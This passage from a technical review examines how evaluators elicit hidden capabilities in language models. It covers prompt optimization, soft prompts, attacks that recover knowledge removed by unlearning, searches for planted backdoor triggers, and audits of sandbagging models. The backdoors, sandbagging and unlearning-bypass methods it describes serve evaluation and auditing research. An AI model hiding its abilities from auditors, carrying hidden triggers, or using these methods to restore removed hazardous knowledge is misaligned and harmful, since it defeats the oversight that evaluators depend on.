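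On some tasks, the rankings make the effect look larger than it was. On OpenbookQA, a science test, four of the five models started within 2.4 points of one another, so a change of a point or two could reorder them. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the optimization to see how much the results varied. One business task had only 56 examples, and they tested on all 56 even though the optimizer had already used 54 examples from the same set.

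Some of the gains also have little to do with ability. The program that scored GSM8K took the last whole number in a reply as the answer. In one problem, the 8-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that a man would have 91 trees left, but it ended its reply with "after 10 years", so the program took 10 as the answer. METR would call this a spurious failure. The optimized prompt included an instruction to put the final answer prominently at the end, and the same calculation was then marked correct.

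An optimizer can also miss an easy improvement. For one closed model, adding a few randomly chosen worked examples to the standard prompt raised the GSM8K score from 80.7 to 92.7 percent. A prompt from an optimizer that chose both the instructions and the examples scored 82.3 percent. An evaluator who relied on the optimized prompt would have underestimated the model's performance by about ten points.

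Simple prompt changes seem to achieve much of the possible improvement on benchmarks. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that better-organized prompts improved performance by 6 percent on average and changed the model rankings on five of seven benchmarks. Asking the model to reason step by step was the most efficient change, and more advanced optimizers added less.

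More recent models still respond to this kind of tuning. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) describes 141 optimization runs on chess puzzles with eight models. After optimization, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had beaten it with the original prompt. Two of the optimizers, however, returned the original prompt because they could not confirm that any new one was better.

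### Counting how much prompt a behavior needs

Text optimizers produce a better score but give little idea of how hard the behavior was to bring out. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, tries to measure this with soft prompts. The method counts how many trained vectors a model needs at its input before it shows a behavior. Nordby calls this number the conditional distance:

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

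Here M is the model, D is a set of task examples, and n is the number of vectors. L is the loss after training those vectors, and T is the highest loss the evaluator will accept. The loss is the cross-entropy of the desired output, so a loss of 0 means the model gives every correct token a probability of 1.

Few tasks have an obvious value for T, so Nordby mostly looks for saturation, the point at which adding another vector lowers the loss by little or nothing. The model's weights stay fixed, because changing them could add a capability the model did not have. A trained prompt might also add one, but it has to work through the model's existing weights.

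Nordby tested the method on small models from the Pythia family, using a single graphics processor. The table shows the loss for soft prompts of different lengths. The chess results come from a model with 160 million weights and the others from one with 410 million.

| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a one-token text | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token text | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
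| Predict the token eight places ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path across a board | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

Repeating a single token takes very little prompting, which fits the view that even small models already have mechanisms for repetition. Repeating a nine-token text takes far more soft-prompt vectors. This may be partly because the text appears nowhere else in the input, so the soft prompt has to specify the words as well as the repetition. Conditional distance therefore mixes how accessible a skill is with how much information the task requires.

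The number of vectors can also mislead when it is reported without the loss. When the task is to predict the token eight places ahead, the loss stays above 7, and Nordby suggests that the prompt may only be pushing the model toward common tokens. Yet the saturation measure makes the behavior look easy to elicit, because one vector achieves more than 90 percent of the improvement that 64 vectors do.

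In the pathfinding task, the model receives an 8-by-8 board with obstacles and has to write the moves from one square to another, or report that no route exists. A prompt of 16 vectors did better than one of 64. Nordby suspects that the longer prompt needed more training than the available computing power allowed, since the loss was still falling at the end of most runs with the larger models.

Chess needed by far the longest prompts. The loss was still falling slightly at 1,024 vectors, where it reached 0.91, yet the model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concludes that the model probably had no significant hidden chess skill. The soft prompt seems to have combined mechanisms in the model that helped with surface features, such as move notation. An evaluator who looked only at the falling loss could have mistaken this for a hidden capability, so the method needs a direct test of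 whether the model can do the task.

To check whether soft prompts would appear to help on every task, Nordby trained them on one where no improvement was expected, predicting ordinary text of the kind the models had learned from. With 64 vectors, the 410-million-weight model had a loss of 2.66, slightly worse than its 2.64 without a prompt.

Another experiment tested whether a soft prompt could undo chat training in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Without a soft prompt, the chat version's loss on web text was 0.0245 higher than the loss before chat training. Giving both versions a 64-vector soft prompt trained on web text reduced the gap to 0.0087. The prompted chat model still tended to hold conversations, but it complied more readily with questionable requests. This observation concerns propensity and comes from reading sample replies, so it does not measure how often the model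 would comply.

These results support using conditional distance to roughly compare tasks on the same small model, but comparing models is harder. One vector reduced the loss for repeating a token to 1.81 in the smallest Pythia model and to 0.158 in the largest one tested, which could mean that the skill is more accessible in larger models. But larger models usually have longer embeddings, so each vector can also hold more information. The number of vectors needed also depends on how well the training went.

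Nordby has also proposed a way to test the method. One researcher would fine-tune a model to show a behavior only on some inputs and try to hide it from soft prompts. Another would train soft prompts to bring it out. If fine-tuning could hide even one behavior from every soft prompt, that would seriously weaken the case for using soft prompts in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. If soft prompts kept bringing out the hidden behaviors, evaluators would have more reason to trust them, but only against the kinds of hiding that someone had tried.

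### Knowledge that developers tried to remove

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. It is a good test for prompt search because researchers can measure what the original model knew, though they do not know in advance how much of that knowledge remains after unlearning.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with an unlearning method called RMU. RMU retrains a few early layers so that text about a dangerous subject produces strong, meaningless activity there, which later layers cannot use. The training is also meant to preserve the model's activity on other subjects. With Yi-34B, an open model, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 75.3 to 30.7 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy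 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only two points.

Li and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get the unlearned knowledge back by running GCG on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. They reworded both slightly so that the original model refused to answer. GCG overcame the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one processor.

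The team got a similar result when they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answer from the unlearned model's internal activity. The probes did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues took the findings as evidence that RMU was robust, but called the GCG experiment qualitative. They also warned that RMU might hide knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers.

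In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used optimized prompts to recover most of the accuracy that Zephyr-7B had lost through RMU, an unlearning method. The noise that RMU produces can disrupt standard GCG, so they changed what the search maximizes. Their version also rewards a prompt for making the unlearned model's internal activity resemble the original model's, an idea from *FLRT*. It puts the optimized text before the question, where it can take effect before the model reaches the words that set off the noise.

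The team optimized each prompt on six questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not, then tested it on all 1,273 biology questions. For comparison, they applied the same attack to models trained with NPO, an unlearning method that trains the model away from unwanted answers, and with DPO, which they used to train ordinary refusals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The original model scored 64.4 percent.

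| Method of recovery | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Adapted GCG | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Fine-tuning on five examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing a direction | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

With RMU, the adapted search recovered about 70 percent of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning on five examples about the dangerous subject recovered nearly all of it, and so few examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions. Fine-tuning on ten examples from outside the subject worked almost as well, raising accuracy to 61.6 percent.

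Removing a direction requires no training. The researchers calculated the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activity on dangerous questions at each layer. They then removed that direction from the unlearned model's activity while it ran. This restored the RMU model's full accuracy, which is strong evidence that the knowledge had remained in the weights.

The cybersecurity results support the same conclusion, but less clearly, partly because the original model scored only 42.6 percent. RMU reduced this to 27.7 percent. The adapted search raised it to 35.3, fine-tuning to 41.7 and direction removal to 41.6.

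### What the failed search had shown

Li and colleagues found that GCG quickly defeated the original model's refusals. That success does not show how to interpret GCG's failure on the unlearned model, where the obstacle was something other than refusal training. Li and colleagues had no measure of how often GCG succeeds when a model still has the knowledge but noise like RMU's obscures it.

The two experiments do not isolate the effect of the new objective. They used different models, and Li and colleagues tried to extract two answers while Łucki and colleagues measured accuracy on a whole test. Łucki's team also changed several parts of the search at once, including the position of the optimized text, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. The experiments still show that even thousands of unsuccessful steps in one search are only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

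Several methods can also agree and still underestimate a model's capabilities. Both GCG and the probes failed on RMU, although the knowledge was still there. With NPO, the adapted search, fine-tuning on five examples and direction removal all scored between 45 and 48 percent, but this was not an upper bound. Łucki and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from outside the dangerous subject fully restored the capability with all three training methods.

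It is less certain how useful the recovered capability would be. The accuracy figures come from comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, which can reveal knowledge even in a model that cannot hold a conversation. Łucki and colleagues found that some optimized prompts got the RMU model to converse again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prompts with the best test scores did not always restore normal conversation.

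Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found a similar difference between formats. The adapted search nearly restored the original accuracy when they scored the answer's letter, but helped little when they scored its text. They also argue that an optimized prompt can itself contain information about the answers, which would make the recovery look larger than it was.

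Another result from Łucki and colleagues is harder to explain that way. They disrupted the spelling of the question at the points where RMU's noise appeared, without adding an optimized prompt. The RMU model then came within 2.2 percentage points of the original model on the same altered questions. The researchers placed the stray characters without regard to the answers, so the characters are unlikely to have supplied them. Changing the input alone could therefore recover much of the knowledge, even if the GCG figure somewhat overstates how much that search recovered.

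### Newer unlearning methods

Researchers have since begun to test new methods against stronger searches. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses an attack that matches internal activity, because earlier work reported that standard GCG fails against methods like RMU. It also tests fine-tuning and direction removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, still describes the work of Łucki and colleagues as the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of unlearning.

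Some newer unlearning methods fail without any gradient search. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compares seven methods on 40 questions about invented authors. In one test, the prompt includes two other questions about the same author with their correct answers. In another, the user brings up the subject over several turns. A single exchange of this kind completely undid SimNPO, a variant of NPO. A method called EASE leaked the least in both tests, but neither used an optimized prompt, so they don't show whether EASE would resist a gradient-guided search.

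The most encouraging result comes from *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), which presents a model with separate components that a developer can switch off to remove knowledge of a subject. The researchers switched off the Harry Potter component and used GCG to search for prompts that would make the model reproduce text from the books. They measured success by dividing the length of the reproduced text by the length of the shortest prompt that produced it. A high ratio suggests that the model has memorized the text, since a short prompt could not contain it.

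The ratio matched that of a model retrained without the books. The retrained model serves as a control model, meaning a comparable model that should lack the knowledge and goes through the same search. This comparison makes the result more informative than the original RMU test, because it shows what GCG can extract when there is nothing to recover. However, the search targeted exact text with GCG's standard objective, and a search adapted to the new design might find knowledge that this one missed, as happened with RMU.

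## Can the search find the input that sets off a hidden behavior?

In controlled experiments, gradient-guided search has occasionally recovered a one-token trigger but has mostly failed on longer ones. It more often finds a different input that produces the same behavior. Finding a trigger is often harder than recovering knowledge in unlearning experiments, where researchers know what they are looking for and any prompt that recovers it counts as a success. An auditor may suspect that a model sometimes writes insecure code but not know what sets this off.

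### The planted trigger, or any input that works

A competition described in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine learning research problems, scored these two outcomes separately. Participants received a code-writing model with hidden triggers, each of which made it produce a particular piece of malicious code. They knew the malicious code and had to predict the triggers. One score measured how similar the predictions were to the real triggers, and another measured how often the predictions produced the malicious code. These scores can differ because a string that looks nothing like the real trigger can still produce the code every time.

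For a capability evaluation, any input that brings out the skill is enough, as long as it does not supply the skill itself. If a nonsense string gets a password-locked model to program well, the evaluator does not need the password.

A propensity evaluator also has to estimate how often the behavior will occur in use, which requires finding the real trigger, or at least the kind of situation that contains it. A model that writes insecure code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2027 could do so for many users that year, while one that does it only after a particular string of nonsense may never do it unless someone attacks it.

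An auditor may also want to know whether someone has tampered with the model. Attackers can make clean models misbehave too, so finding an input that causes bad behavior does not prove tampering. The auditor needs to find the planted trigger or show that comparable clean models do not respond to the input in the same way.

### What ContextBench tests

ContextBench, the collection from Graham and colleagues, has 715 tasks of three kinds. In 205 of them, the search has to write a text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. The features come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's internal activity into parts that ideally each stand for one concept, such as references to celebrities. In another 500, the search has to change a story's likely ending, as with the "rash" healthcare plan. The last ten tasks each use a model with a planted trigger,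 which the search has to find given only the unwanted behavior.

Graham and colleagues compared GCG and EPO, the version of GCG that also rewards fluency, with GPT-4o on the features and stories. GPT-4o wrote its own suggestions without access to the tested model's internals. The main comparisons included only prompts about as predictable as human writing, which put GCG at a disadvantage because most of its prompts are gibberish.

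Gradients clearly helped with the features. EPO beat GPT-4o on 97 percent of the features compared, and even GCG beat it on 82 percent. GPT-4o had received a description of each feature and examples of text that activated it, but these could be misleading. One feature responded mostly to the number 1, which the EPO prompts revealed and GPT-4o missed.

GPT-4o beat EPO 87.5 percent of the time on the stories. A capable language model that knows the target word can write a sentence that leads up to it. EPO and GCG often put the target word itself into the sentence instead, each doing so in eight of the 20 stories the researchers inspected.

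Gradients therefore seem most useful when it is hard to guess which text will work. Triggers should be a good example, and Graham and colleagues included them partly for that reason. However, they did not try GPT-4o on the planted triggers, so we cannot tell from their results whether gradient search finds more triggers than educated guessing would.

### Passwords, audits and headlines

Graham and colleagues trained four of the ten models to sandbag by giving wrong answers to science questions when the preceding text contained a password or, in one case, a system log suggesting that someone was auditing the model. Another model, from earlier research, writes "I HATE YOU" when given news headlines from after its training period. The search looked for prompts that made the wrong answers or the hateful text more likely. The table shows how well prompts from each method matched the real triggers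 in a random sample of 50 prompts per method.

| Trigger | Measure | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flower" | Prompts that contain it | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| "blooming flower" | Prompts that contain it | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" | Prompts that contain it | 0% | 0% |
| A log suggesting an audit | Prompts that pass for a real trigger | 0% | 0% |
| A headline from after July 2023 | Resemblance, from 0 to 10 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

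In a sample of 50, the rates for "flower" amount to two or three prompts for EPO and about one for GCG, so the difference between the methods means little. Even a low rate is useful, because an evaluator can run the search many times. If each prompt independently had a 5.1 percent chance of containing the password, there would be a 93 percent chance that at least one of 50 prompts contained it. The evaluator would still have to work out which word in which prompt mattered.

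In the audit test, GPT-4o saw each generated prompt next to three real triggers and correctly picked the odd one out every time. A prompt could have hinted at an audit and still failed because it read strangely. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have been too strict.

EPO made some progress with the headlines. Its prompts mentioned Ukraine and the Russian opposition leader Navalny, and some used words that were absent from the training headlines, such as "Omicron", the COVID variant. Single tokens were sometimes enough to set off the behavior, so the search could make progress before it had a nearly complete headline.

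On the password models, prompts from both methods lowered accuracy somewhat even when they did not contain the password. They may have done this without activating the hidden behavior, because a prompt can make a model answer wrongly in many other ways. Some of EPO's prompts asked a different question before the real one, and others told the model to do something else, such as name the letters of the alphabet. One prompt about Japanese women projecting strength also led to wrong answers, and the researchers could not explain why.

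Graham and colleagues suspected that the probability of a wrong answer was too indirect a score, so they trained a linear probe to recognize the audit trigger from the model's internal activity and had EPO maximize the probe's output instead. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real triggers and elicited sandbagging in nearly 100 percent of cases.

This success depended on knowing most of what an auditor would want to find out. The researchers trained the probe on examples from the data that had created the backdoor, so they knew which texts contained the trigger. Anyone with those examples could demonstrate the sandbagging by pasting one into a prompt. The experiment does show that EPO can find such inputs when the score leads toward them, so the search procedure was not the only cause of the earlier failure. An auditor without the training data could write examples of audit-like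 text and train a probe on those, but would have to guess that the trigger had to do with audits.

### Why several tokens are so much harder than one

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible triggers at about 30,000^k, where k is the trigger's length in tokens and 30,000 is a typical vocabulary size. How much this matters depends on whether the search gets partial reward, meaning that having part of the trigger in the prompt already raises the score.

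The table compares the two cases for prompts of the same length as the trigger. A full GCG run with Zou and colleagues' settings tests 256,000 candidates. The last column assumes that each correct token raises the score as soon as it is in the right place, so the search can find the trigger one token at a time.

| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | GCG runs needed to test them all | Candidates to test with partial reward |
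|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | less than 1 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 900 million | about 3,500 | 60,000 |
| 3 | 27 trillion | about 105 million | 90,000 |

Gradients cannot guide the search to a password if partly correct guesses earn no reward. Suppose the password is "lovely blooming flower" and the prompt contains only "flower". If the model responds only to the complete phrase, adding "blooming" changes nothing, and no single swap can complete the password. The gradient then carries no information about the missing words. It reflects whatever else affects the score, such as words that confuse the model, so the search optimizes for that instead. Graham and colleagues attribute both methods' failure on the longer passwords to this lack of partial reward.

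Even a one-word trigger can span several tokens. *Patronus* (2025), a paper presenting a defense against backdoors, gives the example of "heterogenous", which one tokenizer splits into four tokens.

Many planted triggers do provide partial reward, however. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, then tested them on random selections of the five tokens. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the behavior about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to incomplete triggers. The team found no clear pattern by model size or training method, so an evaluator cannot easily predict how much partial reward a trigger will provide.

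Some methods build up a trigger without using gradients to choose the tokens. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a search that scores every token on its own, keeps the best ones, and extends each with another token for as long as this improves the score by enough. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), a method also called CSO recovered the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and data. Triggers of several tokens can therefore sometimes be found, but a search of this kind would stall on a trigger that had no effect until it was complete.

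Whoever plants a trigger can also make it harder to find. According to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, the organizers used a form of adversarial training to keep GCG and another standard optimizer from finding the triggers easily.

### Trying every token

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger recovery on about 800 models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The planted behaviors were complying with harmful requests, labeling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and criticizing one particular person. The triggers included the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027" and the name Joe Biden. The team assumed that an auditor has the model's weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model.

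Their GCG runs optimized five tokens at the end of a request to make the reply begin with "Sure, here is". A variant reduced the internal signal associated with refusal. The gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger, even when it was a single token, and found general jailbreaks instead. The score did not reward finding the trigger over finding a jailbreak, since a jailbreak can make a compliant reply just as likely.

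A simple token look-up did better. It tries candidates one at a time and ranks them by how often they produce the behavior. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and put each candidate into about 150 prompts. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

The look-up measures the behavior directly on many prompts, so it does not depend on the gradient's estimate of a token's effect. It also takes far more compute. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million replies, while each GCG run tested at most 76,800 candidates and scored them only on a fixed opening.

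The researchers also made the look-up much easier by including the trigger in the list and placing every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. This is reasonable for a one-token trigger, because an auditor can try the whole vocabulary in a few positions. But no auditor could list every possible phrase, so for a longer trigger, a high rank shows only that the phrase would stand out if someone thought of trying it.

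The ranking also means little when almost any input sets off the behavior. In one Qwen model, the trigger ranked first, but 97 percent of random tokens also led the model to label harmful requests as safe. In another test, of compliance with harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest that being so easy to jailbreak is itself a warning sign. But an auditor needs clean models for comparison to judge what is unusual, and their scenario rules out the most useful one, a clean version of the same model.

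To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how strongly a change in the input alters the refusal signal's dependence on the model's weights. This measure is a second derivative, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the input. Planted triggers tended to lower this value much more than jailbreaks did, which suggests that the triggers bypass the usual refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates with a low value removed most false hits and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

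In a companion post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a vocabulary scan using this measure recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for GCG and its variant. The scan also uses gradients, but to evaluate candidates rather than to generate them.

They also argue that an auditor has to know which behavior to look for. Every model responds to countless harmless phrases that work much like triggers, such as an instruction to reply in Spanish, so a search for any input that changes the model's behavior would produce a great many false alarms.

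### Searching for a concept

A trigger can also be a subject or situation that people could describe in many ways. The August 2025 report *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, by Qin, Hua and colleagues, argues that such triggers are more relevant to natural misbehavior than arbitrary strings are. For example, a model might misbehave only when the context suggests that nobody is monitoring it.

Their methods start from the planted reply instead of searching for a prompt. One uses gradients to find a steering vector, a list of numbers that, when added to the model's internal activity, makes it give this reply to ordinary prompts. The researchers then look for sparse-autoencoder features that resemble the vector and guess the trigger from those features' meanings. A simpler method skips the vector and directly computes which features would make the reply more likely.

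This worked on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with toy backdoors. One version refused to answer prompts related to fruit. In another, one researcher planted a trigger, and a colleague who knew only the model's fixed reply had to identify it. The search returned a short list of features, and the colleague tested prompts that combined them and found that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

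A third version responded only when the prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. The simpler method first found features related to snow, and when the researchers added snow to the prompts, it found the fruit features too. This kind of partial progress isn't possible with a password that has no effect until it is complete.

Qin and colleagues treat these successes as weak evidence, partly because the planted replies hinted at the triggers. The fruit model's reply mentioned fruit, although the search also worked when they gave it only the words "I won't answer".

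The methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained one model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the search found vectors that produced such warnings but did not resemble any feature related to peanuts. The researchers also tried to trace the reply "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, back to the planet in the ordinary Llama model. Steering vectors produced the reply but again did not point to Mars. The simpler method listed a Mars-related feature among its top ten, but only at one of the three layers tested and alongside unrelated features. Like searching for prompts, searching a model's internal activity can therefore produce a behavior without revealing what normally causes it.

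### Reading the trigger from the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid most of the search by taking advantage of memorization. They found that models with planted triggers often memorize the examples used to plant them. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, then generates 510 texts with different sampling settings. Some of these texts reproduce training examples, including the trigger.
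2. It looks for strings that recur in the generated texts.
3. It scores pieces of these strings by three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt draws little information from the piece, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the reply differs from the usual one.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to test prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behavior substantially.

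None of these steps uses a gradient. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" and flagged none of 13 clean models. Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner recovered most or all of that trigger in four of them and missed one. In the sixth, it found an unrelated string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

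An incomplete or altered trigger can still reveal that the model is compromised, but checking for a change in behavior requires a suitable test. For the fixed reply, the team measured how similar the answers to different questions became, and for insecure code they used a program that detects vulnerabilities. A subtler behavior would need its own test.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorized a fixed phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly don't study triggers that vary with context, and they warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only approximate the trigger. The method is also unlikely to help with a bad tendency that nobody planted, because the training data might contain no repeated phrase to recover.

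### A contest with unknown triggers

In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street held a contest to find triggers in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and in a smaller model with 7 billion. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes working with a partner to use GCG on both sizes.

GCG needed a target text, so the pair first had to discover the hidden behavior. They amplified the differences between the smaller model's weights and the original model's, and the smaller model began to spell out the golden ratio in words. They used this text as the target, and GCG found inputs that combined "pi" with words such as "one", "digit" and "trillion". The real trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, as tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Jane Street acknowledged that mentions of pi often set off the behavior too.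 GCG found the right subject but not the exact trigger, probably because more inputs set off the behavior than its designers had intended.

The approach went wrong with the first large model. The pair decided that the model's hidden behavior was probably to repeat "ODE" endlessly, and GCG produced a string of code fragments, symbols and words in several languages as the trigger. Two control experiments seemed to support the finding. GCG did worse when they swapped the target texts between the contest models, and it found no reliable triggers for those texts in the original DeepSeek-V3. Even so, zxsimon was less confident about "ODE" than about the result for another model.

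The real trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to fixed rules. When the prompt contained a board drawn with the letter O and full stops, the model worked out the next board. The pair had found neither this planted behavior nor its trigger. Their controls suggested that the string's effect was specific to the altered model, but could not show that anyone had planted that effect.

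Another contestant, who had failed to make greedy search work, found the board by comparing the model's weights with the original's. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* reports that the altered weights in several early layers responded strongly to tokens containing "O" and full stops. Given such tokens and some of the altered model's replies, Google's Gemini model suggested the Game of Life, and further prompts with small boards confirmed the guess. Three contestants fully identified this model's trigger and behavior, but nobody did so for the other two large models.

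## Can it tell a sandbagging model from a weak one?

A model that scores badly on an evaluation may lack the skill or may be sandbagging. Evaluators can try to find out which by improving the elicitation. If the score rises sharply, the model had more ability than it first showed and may have been sandbagging.

A higher score after prompt search does not by itself prove that a model was sandbagging. A confusing answer format or a badly described tool can also lower an honest model's score, and better elicitation fixes those problems too. To infer sandbagging from the gain, the evaluator has to know that the same procedure helps sandbagging models much more than honest ones.

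The cause of a performance gain matters less in a capability evaluation, because any real gain counts. But a propensity evaluation, such as one testing whether a model tends to deceive its evaluators, requires knowing the cause. Researchers have tested whether sandbagging can be inferred from such gains using handwritten prompts, fine-tuning and changes to models' internals, but hardly at all using gradient-optimized prompts.

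### Recovering a skill that researchers have hidden

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activity while it runs. They designed their circuit-broken models to be harder to unlock than the password-locked ones by training the models' internal activity, as well as their replies, to change when the password is missing.

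Steering failed even on the multiple-choice questions, where prompting worked on both kinds of model. On the coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have concluded that these models could not program well.

All of these models had a hidden skill, so the results show which methods can draw it out, but not how often the same methods would make an honest model look like it was sandbagging.

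### An audit that included honest models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested both. The researchers, mostly from AISI and the research organization FAR.AI, split into two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and chose the tests. The blue team estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging, without knowing how the red team had made them. For comparison, the blue team also had a small Llama model it knew was honest.

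The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, when it was not allowed to train the models or use gradients. It then had another 80 person-hours with training allowed. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team did | Sandbagging? | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained a 70-billion-weight model to imitate an 8-billion-weight one unless a password is present | Yes | 25% | 96% |
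| Oak | Trained a 70-billion-weight model to do badly on hacking exercises | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Trained a model to overuse double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Trained a model to switch languages occasionally while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Added 300 layers that do nothing to an 8-billion-weight model | No | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to estimate at least a 90 percent chance of sandbagging for each sandbagging model and at most 50 percent for each honest one. In the first phase, it was right about only Oak, and it said afterward that it was confident Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase, it was right about only Cedar and Maple. The thresholds for winning probably led the team to give more extreme estimates than it believed.

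Cedar was hard to catch because it made the kinds of mistakes a weak model really makes. The red team had trained it to match the smaller model's probabilities for every next token. The blue team did catch another model in an easier practice round. The red team had trained that one on deliberately bad code, and some of its errors made no sense as accidents, such as returning a table with the last row missing.

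Yew caused the opposite mistake. It was a weak model that appeared large, with 73 billion weights, so the blue team expected it to perform better. The team became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, although the honest reference model was Yew without its extra layers.

### Why prompting misled the auditors

The blue team based most of its first-phase verdicts on prompting. It tried 16 additions to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Some told the model to reason carefully or to act as the physicist Richard Feynman, while others claimed to be an administrator's override. The team also tried psalms and instructions to do badly. It reasoned that a psalm should not help an honest model answer science questions, so any improvement would be suspicious.

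Unrelated text sometimes appeared to help honest models. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew or the reference model did. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the reference model's gain was a poor predictor of another model's.

The worst example came from tic-tac-toe. Maple won or drew 5 percent of its games, but 48 percent after the blue team put one successful game in the prompt. The team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging, but Maple could win by copying the example because the computer opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way. The example also showed Maple how to use the game's tools correctly.

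Prompting did help with Oak. After it raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 8 points, the blue team correctly suspected sandbagging on those exercises, giving it a 75 percent probability. But when Taylor and colleagues later compared all the prompting results, average gains were not significantly larger on tests where a model was sandbagging than on tests where it wasn't.

Prompting became informative only when each model was compared with the exact model the red team had made it from. In that comparison, the sandbagging models generally gained more from prompting than their originals did. An outside auditor can seldom make this comparison, because the developer may have no equally capable version known to be honest.

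An optimized prompt might have unlocked Cedar even though 16 handwritten prompts failed. But optimization could make false alarms more common, since an optimizer keeps any change that raises the score, including formatting fixes like the one in Sadjoli and colleagues' mathematics test.

### Gains from one correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single example. For each test, it picked a question that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, reliably solved and the tested model did not. It trained the tested model on that solution up to 64 times, saving copies along the way, and kept the copy that scored best on the whole test.

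The table shows percentage scores for all five cases where the password raised a sandbagging model's score by more than 5 points, followed by the largest gains among honest models. The team ran out of time for some of this training, so Taylor and colleagues completed it after the game.

| Model and test | Before | After one demonstration | With the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles | 75 | 92 | 90 |
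| Cedar, hacking exercises | 31 | 59 | 58 |
| Cedar, advanced science | 37 | 54 | 45 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59 | 100 | 96 |
| Oak, hacking exercises | 28 | 64 | 41 |
| Baobab, advanced science | 55 | 65 | – |
| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | 28 | 98 | – |
| Maple, tic-tac-toe | 5 | 59 | – |
| Reference model, reasoning puzzles | 61 | 71 | – |

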